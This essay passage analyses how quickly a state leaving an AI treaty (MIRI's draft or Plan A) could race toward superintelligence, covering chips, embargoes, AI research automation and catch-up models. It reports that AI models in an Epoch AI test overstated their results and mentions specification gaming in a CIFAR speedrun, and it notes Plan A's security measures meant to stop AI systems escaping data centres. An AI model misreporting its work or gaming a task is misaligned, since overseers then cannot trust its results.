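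Two tests in 2026 examined more open-ended research, and AI did much worse. In October, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reported Epoch AI's test of whether AI could match a recent human invention it had never seen, a training method in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, despite running experiments on thousands of dollars' worth of computing time. Both models also overstated their results. Two newer models did better without fully matching the method, but they already knew about it, so their results are weaker evidence of an ability to invent. The test covered only one invention, and matching it may be harder than finding some other useful improvement.

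*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis et al., 2026) tested AI agents on two research questions that human researchers had studied but not yet published. The agents did all the engineering themselves, but the original researchers rejected both resulting papers. GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra made the same kinds of mistakes when Kirgis and colleagues repeated the experiment with different software. Two projects are a small sample, but they suggest that AI agents capable of good engineering were not yet good independent researchers.

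There were also signs of improvement. *Fable is SOTA at CIFAR speedrun and specification gaming* describes a contest to train a small image-recognition model as quickly as possible. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 gained most of their speed by shortening the training schedule, while Fable introduced new ideas. However, the contest gives every attempt a clear score, a major advantage that most research lacks. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) tested AI on Epoch AI's work, including planning research projects. The best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 65% on average. Models at that level are useful to a research team, but they leave plenty of work for people to finish or correct.

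AI has solved famous open problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science. Genewein and colleagues mention OpenAI's proof that, under the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow, smoothly forced flows can develop infinite speeds. About 10,000 AI agents found the proof in 88 hours, according to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026). People may have contributed part of the direction. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI adopted the method after hearing about unpublished work by him and a colleague, but OpenAI denies having seen that work.

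In October 2026, OpenAI's AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely used assumption about how hard certain logic problems are for computers. A computer checked the proof, and researchers posted simpler ones within days, as Lance Fortnow reports in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). Anthropic published its own refutation in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), and says an internal Claude model found the core algorithm with no human input. This is strong evidence that AI can have original ideas, including algorithms that experts had missed for decades. But these problems were precisely stated, and a computer could check the answers without long experiments. Some parts of AI research are similar, such as making a known calculation run faster. In other parts, researchers may need months and many chips to find out whether an idea works.

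The disappointing results in open-ended research may soon be out of date. By December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI had already replaced the main models in both tests. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR (2026), concludes that these abilities are also getting harder to measure.

Cunningham and colleagues tried to estimate how close AI research was to self-sustaining acceleration, in which progress speeds up without additional people or chips. In their model, this requires each additional point of capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index to raise research productivity by at least 15%. Their rough estimate for the period since coding agents appeared was 9%. On these figures, progress would gradually slow in a state that left a treaty with 2026 models and a fixed number of researchers and chips. However, Cunningham and colleagues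 think the 9% figure has been rising and do not rule out that it will cross the threshold soon.

Forecasts of full automation mostly concern when it will happen. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, expects an automated AI researcher by 2028, the early end of the range that Scher and colleagues cite. Eth and Davidson think an early date would make a fast takeoff more likely, because researchers would have had less time to use up the easier software improvements.

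## What would a state have to start from on the day it left?

A state that left an AI treaty would start its sprint with whatever the treaty had let it keep. It would need chips, saved models, knowledge of how to train better ones, and people who could do the work. The sprint could begin within days if the treaty had left all of these intact, but it could take years if the parties had scrapped their chips.

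### Chips and saved models

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that if existing chips keep running under inspection, a country that decided to ignore the agreement might be able to build superintelligence quickly, leaving others little time to stop it. If the parties scrapped both the chips and the industry that makes them, the same country might need a decade or more to rebuild. Scher and colleagues chose to let the chips run because they expect strong inspections, backed by governments willing to enforce the rules, to be enough.

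A state that had chips but nowhere to run them would fall between these extremes. According to Berg and Ho's study for Epoch AI, *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?* (2025), xAI built its Colossus data centre in just over four months, while 16 months would usually count as very fast for a similar project. A state with working data centres could skip construction, but it would have to stop serving customers, and some of its sites might lack the fast connections between chips that a large training run needs.

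Saved models would be available on the first day, since companies would have been running them throughout the treaty. A data centre with 100,000 H100s would take about 40 minutes to pass the post-training ceiling in MIRI's draft. Serious post-training takes much longer, but the state would not have to repeat the original training. Engineers could probably also have found better ways to use the old models during the treaty, because the draft's definition of frontier training methods leaves out prompting.

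Training a much larger model would take longer. Berg and Ho point out that developers first do a series of smaller runs to find problems, and that GPT-4.5 took more time and effort to train than expected. Each run depends on the results of the last, so extra chips can speed up the process only to a point. If a state had kept its chips and staff, a reasonable guess is that it would need a few months to produce the first model clearly better than the old frontier.

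### Research knowledge and teams

The compute needed to reach a given level of capability has fallen about threefold each year, according to an estimate that Scher and colleagues cite. The transformer, the design behind modern language models, alone accounted for a 7.2-fold reduction, or nearly two years of progress at that rate.

If the draft's restrictions on such research worked, a state that left after five years would have five-year-old methods. At the usual rate, research during those years would have cut the compute needed by a factor of more than 200. The state would have to make those discoveries itself, although it could use AI to speed up the search.

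Plan A takes the opposite approach. Companies could keep looking for better algorithms as long as they published them, and an international body called the Consortium would decide which ones were too dangerous to use. *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*, from Forethought, a research group that broadly supports slowing AI down, warns that a state breaking the deal could use all the banned methods almost instantly. Methods that require a new training run would probably take longer. Rivals would have read the same papers, so the banned methods would help whoever was willing to use them first.

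Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, of whom a few hundred are critical to frontier development. David Luan, then head of Amazon's AGI lab, said in 2025 that there were fewer than 150 people he would trust with a huge amount of compute. Under the draft treaty, inspectors could interview former AI researchers, track where they work, and place auditors in organisations that used to do frontier research.

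But a government could find such a small group quickly. Many of its members might still be doing related work, because the draft allows specialised AI such as self-driving cars. Recalling them might take weeks, and they might need months to regain their old pace, though there is no close precedent for either estimate. The draft also promises protection and asylum to whistleblowers, so a government that started recruiting before it left might be exposed. Under Plan A, a departing state would avoid most of this delay, because its companies would have been training models all along.

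### Would a departing state give notice?

Under MIRI's draft, a departing state must give 12 months' notice and, during that time, help certify that it will be unable to build dangerous AI after it leaves. The draft also bars non-members from having any chips that could lead to superintelligence if unsupervised. A state that followed this procedure would therefore give up the hardware it needed to develop AI quickly. That might be acceptable to a government tired of inspections, but it would defeat the purpose of leaving to race ahead.

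Finke recommends a four-month notice period because of a different danger. A country outside the agreement might obtain enough chips to train at the treaty's limit and start building a data centre for them, and members should be able to withdraw in time to stay ahead of it. Finke chose four months because the fastest frontier data centre so far took about that long to build, although the fastest planned gigawatt-scale one would take 12. Four months would be fairly short, at the 28th percentile of notice periods in a study of 86 international agreements.

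The calculation assumes that members cannot reliably predict or prevent an outsider's build-up, and that construction does not get faster. It also estimates how soon members need to be free to act, rather than how much warning they need when one of them leaves.

A state determined to sprint might not wait even four months. Finke argues that if the parties can't switch off each other's chips, they comply mainly to protect their reputations. A government that expected to dominate the others within a year would have much less reason to protect its reputation than one that expected to keep trading with them. It would also lose part of its head start by announcing its exit date in advance.

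A state that gave notice could use the time to hire researchers and plan its first experiments. Finke raises a similar concern about treaties with a fixed end date, since developers who expected the limits to lapse could prepare for a burst of work. Giving notice would also help a state that wanted to stay on good terms with the others. If it left without notice, its rivals would have good reason to assume the worst about its intentions.

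Finke also mentions proposals in which the parties hold the keys to one another's AI infrastructure and can halt development by withholding them. This delay would not depend on the departing state's good faith.

### Where Plan A would put the chips

Plan A relies on a version of this idea. As Forethought describes it, the United States would put nearly all its data centres in Mongolia, and China would put its data centres in Canada. Each side's chips would need encrypted "continue" messages from the other. If the United States broke the deal, China could stop sending the messages and destroy the American data centres.

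Using figures from Plan A's team, Forethought calculates that the world's compute would grow about 100-fold between 2030 and 2033, and another 100-fold by 2040. Plan A's team estimates that each tenfold increase would make an intelligence explosion about five times as fast. A sprint using the world's 2033 compute could therefore go about 25 times as fast as one using its 2030 compute, leaving rivals far less time to respond.

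Each country would also keep some chips in "cold storage", beyond its rival's reach. Forethought says these reserves would match the countries' holdings before the deal, when the United States had 80% of the world's compute, China 8% and everyone else 12%. By 2040 the United States would have 35% of all other compute, China 20% and everyone else 45%. If the exposed data centres were destroyed, the American advantage over China would grow from less than 2:1 to 10:1. If the United States left, it would lose most of its capacity, but China would lose an even larger share.

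A departing state might find ways to keep more. Forethought suggests it could secretly disable the shutdown mechanisms, send troops to defend its data centres, or copy its models and algorithms to a safe place before they were destroyed. Plan A's security would make copying difficult. According to *Introducing Plan A*, the data centres' outside connections would be so slow that sending out a model's weights would take decades, and guards would search people for USB drives. These precautions are meant to stop AI systems from escaping, but they would also hinder an owner without a copy elsewhere.

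Mongolia and Canada would have to agree to all this. Friedman objects in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that the plan treats them as convenient locations rather than sovereign states. In *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes a reader who could not imagine Canadian voters letting China build thousands of data centres, especially if Canada was chosen as a soft target for the United States. Mowshowitz thinks this would be one of the easier problems if the economics worked out.

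The owners might be harder to persuade than the hosts. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* (2026) points out that each government would be giving its greatest rival the power to cripple its economy, with no agreed procedure for settling disputes before either side used it. A government might also worry that its rival would use this power for reasons unrelated to AI safety. One of Plan A's creators replied that they had debated how much structure to include and would welcome a better proposal. If governments accepted the rest of Plan A but kept their data centres at home, a state that left would keep everything it had built.

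Forethought leans towards a treaty that first bans new data centres and chip factories, and lets AI improve slowly through better software. A state that left would then start with far fewer chips. But better software leaks to secret projects more easily than chips do. Forethought also thinks that improving AI by adding compute is probably safer, since it can produce models whose reasoning is easier for people to read. It would still begin with limits on hardware, because adding chips later would be much easier than persuading governments to destroy them.

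### Why a hidden project would be slower than an open exit

In their summary of Kokotajlo's interview with 80,000 Hours, Rodriguez and Cox write that about 99% of AI compute is in large data centres that countries could declare to inspectors. They conclude that a project using smuggled chips could not keep up. In one branch of Plan A's scenario, a secret Chinese project has about 500,000 H100-equivalents, while the world has about 200 million at the start of 2029. Plan A estimates that the secret project would need more than a decade to build superintelligence.

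One reader asked why the secret project would need more than ten years, when the scenario's deal takes effect only about a year of unrestricted work away from superintelligence. The team answered that research depends heavily on compute. About half of the 200 million chips would normally be used for AI research, which is 200 times as many as the secret project has.

Under the square-root rule in Gan's model, ten times as many chips make research about three times as fast. Plan A estimates a larger effect, with research becoming five times as fast for each tenfold increase in chips. The rough calculation in the table applies both rules to a year of research that would normally use 100 million chips. It assumes that each project keeps the same number of chips and uses all of them for research, and that each country has the share it held before the deal.

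| Project | H100-equivalents | Time needed under Gan's rule | Time needed under the Plan A team's rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden project in the scenario | 500,000 | 14 years | 41 years |
| Hidden project with 1.5% of the world's chips | 3 million | 6 years | 12 years |
| China, leaving openly with 8% | 16 million | 2.5 years | 3.6 years |
| United States, leaving openly with 80% | 160 million | 9.5 months | 8.6 months |

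These are not forecasts, but the gap between hiding and leaving openly is large. With its chips intact, the United States could do the year's work in less than a year. China would need several years, unless it left later under a treaty that had let its share of the chips grow.

The hidden project could do better than the table suggests if it learned from companies' published research. The team hopes to limit this by having the industry improve AI mainly through more compute, which a hidden project could not copy. Critics reply that a secret project could still find and use algorithms everyone else had agreed to avoid. A new approach could make the estimate even less accurate. Scher and colleagues warn that alternatives to deep learning, the method behind today's leading models, might need far less compute.

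The starting point also depends on when the deal was made. Plan A's scenario starts about a year before AI can fully automate coding. Plan A says hidden projects would be much more worrying if the deal came later, because those projects would begin with AI that could already do much of the research.

### What pooling a country's chips would add

Competing companies repeat some of each other's work, and none of them can use all of a country's chips. A government could take control of the chips and combine them. Berg and Ho estimated in July 2025 what the United States could achieve if it did this and spent about $244 billion a year, the same share of GDP as it spent on the Apollo programme at its peak.

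Berg and Ho calculated that by the end of 2027 the project could have about 27 million H100-equivalents and complete a training run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP. This run would be about 500 times the size of the largest at the time of the study and would put the project about two years ahead of the existing trend. The chips would need 7.4 gigawatts of power, more than New York City uses on average. Berg and Ho think the government could supply this power by giving the project priority over other users and using gas-fired plants that were already planned.

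Most of that gain would come from years of buying chips, so a state could not repeat it in a few months. Combining the chips it already had would be much quicker. Berg and Ho estimate that this alone would give a national project four to five times as much compute as the largest existing one, and bring its progress forward by about a year. Under Gan's rule, research would go a little more than twice as fast as at the largest company.

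Working together, 27 million chips could in principle repeat the training of Grok 4 in about 13 hours, but they would be spread across many data centres, and engineers would have to divide the work so that slow connections didn't delay it. MIRI's draft restricts research into this problem, so a state leaving that treaty might have to solve it first. A state leaving Plan A would probably have more recent experience of running very large systems.

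Berg and Ho also warn that a national project might begin during a war, perhaps over Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced AI chips. Nvidia might then be unable to deliver the chips they assume in their estimate, and the state would have to rely much more on the chips it already had.

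## Could a sprint survive being cut off from chips?

Other states could respond to a treaty exit by refusing to sell the leaver any more AI chips. Such an embargo would cut off new chips, but those already in the leaver's data centres would keep running. American export controls have mostly worked this way. In May 2026 the US Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs these controls, issued guidance on licences for advanced chips. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) quotes a passage under which legitimate data centre operators could go on using and servicing the chips they had "until further notice".

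An embargo therefore does little damage at first, but the damage grows quickly because most of the world's AI compute is new. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, chips shipped in the past two years provide most of the total, even assuming that no older chips have worn out.

### Who controls the supply chain

A few companies dominate each main step in making an AI chip. The market shares in the table come from *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025), a supplement to the *AI 2027* scenario. The timings are rough estimates, based on how close each step is to a working data centre.

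| Step | Who controls it | When a state would notice the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Chip design | American companies, mainly Nvidia; Huawei leads in China | After a year or more, as rivals moved to better chips |
| Lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon | ASML of the Netherlands, the only maker of the most advanced type | After a year or more, but sooner if ASML stopped servicing old machines |
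| Fabrication of the processors | TSMC of Taiwan, with about 90% of the market | Within months |
| High-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to the processor | SK Hynix (about 60%) and Samsung of South Korea; Micron of the United States | Within months, once inventories ran out |
| Packaging, which joins processor and memory in one unit | Mainly TSMC | Within weeks |
| Spare parts for servers, networks and cooling | Companies in many countries | Gradually, as parts failed |
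| Transformers and other power equipment | Companies in many countries | Only when it built new data centres |

An embargo would work fastest at the packaging step. Nearly all advanced AI chips are packaged in Taiwan, according to *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese news report on Epoch AI's customs data. Dean expected packaging and memory, rather than fabrication, to limit the supply of AI chips through 2027. AI chips used at most 3% of the capacity of TSMC's most advanced production lines in 2023, so TSMC could make more processors by moving capacity from other products. TSMC had no such reserve for packaging, because AI chips already used most of its advanced packaging capacity.

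A state could not replace a lost chip supplier during a short sprint. CNAS, an American security think tank, says adding chip manufacturing capacity takes years (CNAS 2026).

MIRI expects the chip stock of any state outside its proposed agreement to shrink as chips break down and become obsolete, but gives no failure rate. Even if a tenth of the chips failed each year, the state would lose only about 5% in six months and 15% in eighteen months. Its engineers could reduce the loss by reusing parts from broken servers.

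### How the cost of an embargo grows

Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has doubled about every nine months since 2024. The total stock has grown at almost the same rate, by a factor of 2.6 in one year, according to Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*.

If the leaver's stock of compute stays fixed while its rivals' stock doubles every nine months, the rivals will have 2^(t/9) times their starting compute after t months. That is about 1.6 times after six months and four times after eighteen.

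The leaver also loses the growth its own chip stock would have had. Under the square-root rule in Gan's model, if that stock had doubled every nine months, research would have been twice as fast after eighteen months. The table shows how much research the leaver would miss, leaving out any acceleration from better AI. The last two columns assume that the leaver is the United States, with 75% of the world's compute. In one, other countries' stock doubles every nine months. In the other, world production continues at its usual pace and other countries receive all of it, including the chips that would have gone to the United States.

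| Months after exit | Rivals' compute relative to the start | Research the leaver misses | US compute relative to everyone else's, if rivals' stock doubles as usual | US compute relative to everyone else's, if rivals get all new chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 0% | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| 3 | 1.3 | 6% | 2.4 | 1.5 |
| 6 | 1.6 | 11% | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| 12 | 2.5 | 21% | 1.2 | 0.4 |
| 18 | 4.0 | 31% | 0.75 | 0.2 |

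A six-month sprint would lose about a ninth of its research, a delay of a few weeks. If AI can reach a decisive level that quickly, an embargo will not prevent it. Over eighteen months, the leaver would lose nearly a third of its research, and its rivals would have four times their original compute to respond with. Better software could make up for some of this, as it made up for a fixed supply of chips in the earlier models of AI research.

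If other countries got all the new chips, they would together overtake the United States in just over five months, instead of about fourteen. In practice it would probably take longer. They would need somewhere to put several times as many chips as they normally receive, and even Colossus, which xAI built unusually quickly, took four months. They would also have to pool their compute, or at least agree on who should use it.

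If the treaty had closed chip factories or slowed their output, the rivals' stock of chips would not start doubling until production recovered, so an embargo would put much less pressure on the leaver. A war or blockade that stopped production in Taiwan would have the same effect, because everyone would be left with the chips they already had.

### China's dependence on foreign chips and tools

China would start with far fewer chips than the United States. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72% of the world's AI compute since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China. If its rivals held the other 90%, China would have to sprint for much longer than the United States to make the same progress. The earlier estimate was that a sprint with 8% of the chips would take two and a half years to do a year's work at the world's normal pace. At the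 current rate of growth, the rivals' compute would increase tenfold in that time.

China gets some of its foreign chips legally. Since January 2026, BIS has reviewed applications to export chips such as Nvidia's H200 to China case by case instead of refusing them by default, according to Baker McKenzie's *BIS revises license review policy for advanced computing commodities*. The US government could end those sales immediately.

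Chinese companies also rent chips in other countries. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026) reports an estimate that they rented the equivalent of about 1 million H100s in 2026, and a forecast that this will reach 2.8 million by the end of 2027. Dean forecast a world total of 40 million by the end of 2026. If a tenth of those were in China, it would have 4 million. On these rough figures, rented chips supply about a fifth of the compute that Chinese developers can use. Those chips are installed and running, but a foreign owner or government could cut off access on the day China left a treaty.

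The United States began restricting Chinese companies' remote access to chips on 19 November 2026. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that exporters now need a licence if they know their chips will go to a data centre that provides "significant" compute to Chinese companies. The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, equivalent to about 760 H100s at roughly 15,800 units each, which is far too few for frontier training. The rule counts linked data centres together, so a company can't avoid it by spreading its work across them.

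Data centres that already served Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". BIS is using its control over future deliveries to influence how owners use chips they already have. This could work on a data centre in Malaysia that wants to keep buying from Nvidia, but it would have much less effect on a government that had already given up foreign supplies to sprint.

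Some early evidence indicates how much losing rented chips could slow a developer. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports, citing people familiar with the matter, that Moonshot AI, a leading Chinese developer, usually leaves six months between major releases and expects that interval to grow to a year or longer if it loses all its overseas compute. Another developer, Z.AI, had hoped to release its next flagship model by the end of 2026, but the new rule could delay it until early 2027 or later. Measures to stop Z.AI from training on American models' answers had already put it behind schedule.

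These are companies' expectations, reported through unnamed sources only a week after the rule took effect. They also concern individual companies. In a national sprint, the Chinese government could give Moonshot chips that now belong to Alibaba or Huawei, so China as a whole might slow down less.

Smuggling could replace a small part of the lost supply. *Documents show Moonshot AI renting Nvidia B300 servers in China* (Stan, 2026) describes a reported deal for 32 servers containing chips that the United States bans from sale to China. Moonshot disputes the documents. At the usual eight chips per server, the deal would provide about 900 H100-equivalents. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), an essay in favour of tighter controls, describes a much bigger case. American prosecutors have charged three people, including a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro, with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers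 to China. At 2025 prices, that sum would buy roughly 80,000 H100-equivalents, which is enough for a serious training run but only about 2% of the 4 million that China may have.

### How many chips China can make itself

Somala and Bye (2026) estimate in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* that Huawei will make about 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, against Nvidia's 6 million. Huawei's best chip has about a seventh of the computing power of Nvidia's B300, so the total computing power of Huawei's output is roughly 25 times smaller. If all 1.5 million chips were as powerful as Huawei's best, they would equal about 750,000 H100s. By comparison, Broadcom shipped 2 million H100-equivalents of Google's AI chips in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to Epoch AI.

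At that rate, six months of Huawei's production would add about 9% to a Chinese stock of 4 million. Other Chinese companies would also add to it. Chan (2026), a Brookings Institution researcher who testified to Congress in April, says Cambricon planned to deliver 500,000 chips in 2026. China's stock would keep growing under a complete embargo on foreign chips, but much more slowly than the stocks of countries that could still buy from TSMC.

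This production also depends on foreign equipment. ASML isn't allowed to sell China its extreme ultraviolet machines, so Chinese factories use older ones and print the finest patterns in several passes. Chan explains that the extra passes ruin more chips and raise the cost of the rest. Anthropic adds that China can't yet make high-bandwidth memory at scale, and that stricter limits on servicing the older machines would hold its factories back further. During a sprint, the loss of foreign engineers and parts would probably reduce output gradually, as machines went out of adjustment or broke down.

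China has plenty of electricity, but Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia shows how little this helps without good chips. Although the centre is one of China's largest, with up to 286 megawatts of power for AI equipment, *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) puts its computing capacity at roughly 7% of that of Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

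### Could anyone embargo the United States?

The United States has the opposite problem, because it has most of the world's AI chips but cannot make many advanced ones without Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands. It also received 78% of new AI compute in the first half of 2026, according to 何, so it has the most to lose if deliveries stop.

American companies could still design chips, and Micron could supply some of the memory. TSMC has a factory in Arizona, but that would not be enough without the packaging lines in Taiwan. Power could also become a problem, because grid capacity, permits and political opposition already limit how quickly Americans can build data centres, according to Carnegie Endowment (2026). During a short sprint, though, the government could take electricity from other users, and without new chips it would have less need for new sites.

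The United States could also retaliate. Under its foreign direct product rule, it claims the right to control goods made abroad with American technology, and Morrison Foerster notes that BIS kept the rule's worldwide reach for advanced chips in November 2026. Washington could refuse to let TSMC use American designs, software or equipment if TSMC supplied America's rivals. ASML would also be vulnerable because it makes light sources for its most advanced machines in San Diego. In the first months, such measures might hurt other countries' chip production more than the embargo hurt American research.

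American allies have objected to Washington's chip policy before. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which capped chip exports to most countries. Industry and American partners and allies protested, and in May the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. Egan (2025), in *Global Compute and National Security*, found that even close allies were becoming sceptical of American economic pressure and calling for compute from other countries.

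This is evidence that allies want to depend less on the United States, but joining an embargo against it would be a much bigger step. Taiwan relies on American weapons, and perhaps on American forces, to deter a Chinese attack, and it would risk that protection by supporting an embargo that Beijing would presumably want. TSMC would also lose its largest market for AI chips. South Korea and the Netherlands have American security guarantees too, although their governments might act differently if they thought the sprint could end in American domination or a loss of control.

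Taiwan would probably not join an embargo in the first few months, and without it, a Dutch embargo on new chipmaking machines would take too long to matter. South Korea could do more damage, because if SK Hynix and Samsung stopped selling memory for American chips, Micron could not quickly replace the lost supply, and production would fall even if TSMC kept operating. But Washington would press South Korea hard to keep selling, and deliveries to the United States would continue while the South Korean government decided.

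MIRI's case for controlling the supply chain assumes a coalition that includes the United States, China and their close allies. Such a coalition could almost certainly stop any other country from making state-of-the-art AI chips. If the United States left, the coalition would be much weaker because it would lose its main chip designers and the government with the most experience of enforcing controls.

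### Do embargoes speed up domestic substitutes?

Chan argues that American restrictions persuaded China to build a chip industry that does not need American technology. Nvidia had at least 90% of China's AI chip market before 2023, but by 2025 Chinese companies had 41%. One Chinese manufacturer has begun testing a domestic version of ASML's older chipmaking machines, and a laboratory in Shenzhen has built a prototype of the most advanced type, though commercial use is probably years away. Chan concludes that controls slow Chinese AI in the near term but may speed up Chinese chipmaking in the long term.

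Anthropic disagrees, pointing out that China launched its main chip programmes years before the controls. It also cites an analysis in which Huawei's total computing output falls from 4% of Nvidia's in 2026 to 2% in 2027. Anthropic competes with Chinese developers and would benefit from stricter controls, but the independent estimates support its view of the gap. Somala and Bye expect Huawei to remain about four years behind through 2030. The 41% market share is also weaker evidence than it seems, because domestic companies automatically gain share when foreign companies may not sell their best products.

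Even if Chan is right about the long term, a factory started on the day of exit would produce nothing useful within six months. Substitutes would help only if the state had developed them before leaving. Each year of export controls before a treaty could therefore make a later embargo on China less effective by giving Chinese companies a reason to prepare for one.

The threat of an embargo would also encourage governments to stockpile. A treaty that tracked AI chips would make it hard to hoard finished chips, but governments could more easily store memory, spare parts and components for chipmaking machines, because these all have ordinary uses.

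## Could other states catch up in time?

An embargo would do little to stop a sprint in its first six months, so other states would also have to restart their own AI development. They could begin to close the gap only after noticing the sprint, judging how serious it was, deciding to respond and restarting their research.

### How long would a response take?

In 1949 the United States similarly had to detect a rival's advance, confirm it and choose a response. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb on 29 August, and an American aircraft collected radioactive dust from the test five days later. Scientists confirmed the test in less than three more weeks, and President Truman announced it on 23 September. He did not order work on the hydrogen bomb to go ahead until 31 January 1950, four months after the announcement.

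Other states would notice an open treaty exit immediately, but judging its significance could take them longer than in 1949, because nobody could be sure what six months of unrestricted AI work would produce. For *AI and International Security* (2026), a paper from OpenAI, Pruet, Makanju and colleagues interviewed senior national security leaders and found none who felt able to predict AI's effects. Jack Shanahan, a retired American general, described decision-makers torn between claims that AI will end the human race and claims that it can't add four-digit numbers. Another expert thought officials had enough information about AI but lacked a "visceral" belief in it.

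A government could save time by planning its response before anyone left the treaty. If it had working data centres, it could start training within days. But Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) uses three months as a plausible length for a new training run, and rivals would keep advancing during that time. The table gives rough durations for each step after an open exit.

| Step | Duration | Basis |
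|---|---|---|
| Notice | None | The state announces its exit |
| Judge | Weeks, perhaps longer | The 1949 precedent |
| Decide | Days with a plan, about four months without one | The 1949 precedent |
| Restart | About three months to a first new model | Epoch AI's example |
| Build data centres, if needed | Another 4 to 12 months | Finke's figures for the fastest projects |
| Close the gap | About 4 to 12 months if the other side stands still | Gan's model |

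On these figures, a prepared government with working data centres would have its first new model three or four months after the exit. A government that took as long to decide as Truman did would have its first after about eight months, too late to affect a six-month sprint.

### How a follower catches up

The time needed to close the gap depends partly on how much the follower can copy. In Gan's model, the follower's own research adds an amount *a* to its capability each month. It also learns from the leader through diffusion, which closes a share *d* of the remaining gap *G* each month:

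follower's monthly progress = a + d × G

If the leader halts, the follower catches up after *T* months:

T = ln(1 + u) / d, where u = d × G / a

Here ln is the natural logarithm, *G* is the gap when the leader halts, and *u* is the ratio of what the follower gains from copying at that moment to what it gains from its own research.

Suppose the follower is six months behind and has been keeping pace with the leader. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if the United States halted, and Gan uses this figure. The catch-up time divided by the lead is (1 + u) × ln(1 + u) / u. A one-year catch-up is twice the six-month lead, so *u* must be about 3.9, which means copying has provided 80% of the follower's progress. *d* is then about 0.13, so copying closes 13% of the remaining gap each month.

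| Months since the leader halted | Share of the gap remaining | Share of the follower's progress that comes from copying |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 80% |
| 3 | 59% | 70% |
| 6 | 31% | 55% |
| 9 | 12% | 33% |
| 12 | 0% | 0% |

The first half of the gap closes in less than four months, but the second half takes more than eight because the follower has less and less left to copy. This is why catching up takes twice as long as the lead. Without copying, the follower would need about 29 months.

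The 80% figure depends heavily on the length of the lead. If the lead were four months and the catch-up time were still 12 months, copying would have to provide 94% of the follower's progress. With an eight-month lead, it would have to provide 58%.

### Why a pause shortens the catch-up time

The formula above assumes that the follower's research moves at a constant speed. In Gan's full model, that research speeds up as the follower gets more compute and better AI, so a follower catches up sooner if it breaks a pause later. The table shows how many months a follower that starts six months behind would need to catch up.

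| Follower | Leaves at the start of the pause | After one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gan's main example | 12.0 | 8.6 | 5.7 |
| The same follower without copying | 20.3 | 13.0 | 7.7 |
| Compute equal to the leader's, without copying | 4.4 | 2.4 | 1.2 |

The middle row is a calculation from Gan's equations, and the other two rows are Gan's own results. A follower with equal compute needs 4.4 months to make the progress that took the leader six, because it has more compute than the leader had at that stage.

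If a trailing state openly left the treaty at the start of the pause, a leading state that took five months to decide would still restart well before the trailing state caught up. If the trailing state left two years into the pause, the leading state would restart less than a month before it caught up. A rival with equal compute would catch up before the leading state restarted, even if it left at the start of the pause.

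A hidden sprint would leave even less time. In Gan's example, a follower that secretly resumes work a year into the pause catches up in 8.6 months. Inspectors who needed ten months to discover the work would be too slow, though they would have been fast enough at the start of the pause.

These numbers are illustrative. Gan chose the model's 12-month starting point by judgement, and Scher and colleagues guessed only about six months for a similar case. The model fits the 12 months only if the follower's own research is as slow as it would be with 1.7% of the leader's compute. China has roughly a seventh as much compute as the United States. Under the model's square-root rule, Chinese research would be about 37% as fast as American research if both had equally capable AI. Gan's results for faster followers suggest the catch-up time would then be about eight months.

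Compute also grows faster in Gan's model than in recent estimates, and slower growth would make the catch-up time fall more slowly during a pause. The 18 months the model allows for reaching AI that surpasses human scientists matter much less. When Gan doubles that time, the catch-up time after two years of pause rises from 5.7 to 5.8 months.

Gan acknowledges a more basic limit of the model, which counts being overtaken as a strategic loss but does not define what the leader would lose. Even if the original leader waits out a 36-month pause while the follower secretly works from the start, the original leader still reaches the final milestone first, in month 39.6.

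### How fast does AI knowledge spread?

Gan calculated the rate of diffusion from estimates of the lead and the catch-up time rather than measuring it directly. Recent history provides a rough check. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, the first reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before answering. Epoch AI notes that several other companies followed within months. One of them, DeepSeek, may have used only a tenth as much training compute. A small team of academics also came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, within seven months of its release.

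Some recent gaps look even shorter. According to *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* by the blogger scaling01, Moonshot's Kimi K3 came out 37 days after Anthropic's Fable 5 and seven days after OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Kimi K3's benchmark results seemed to match those of the American models, but scaling01 doubts that it had really caught up.

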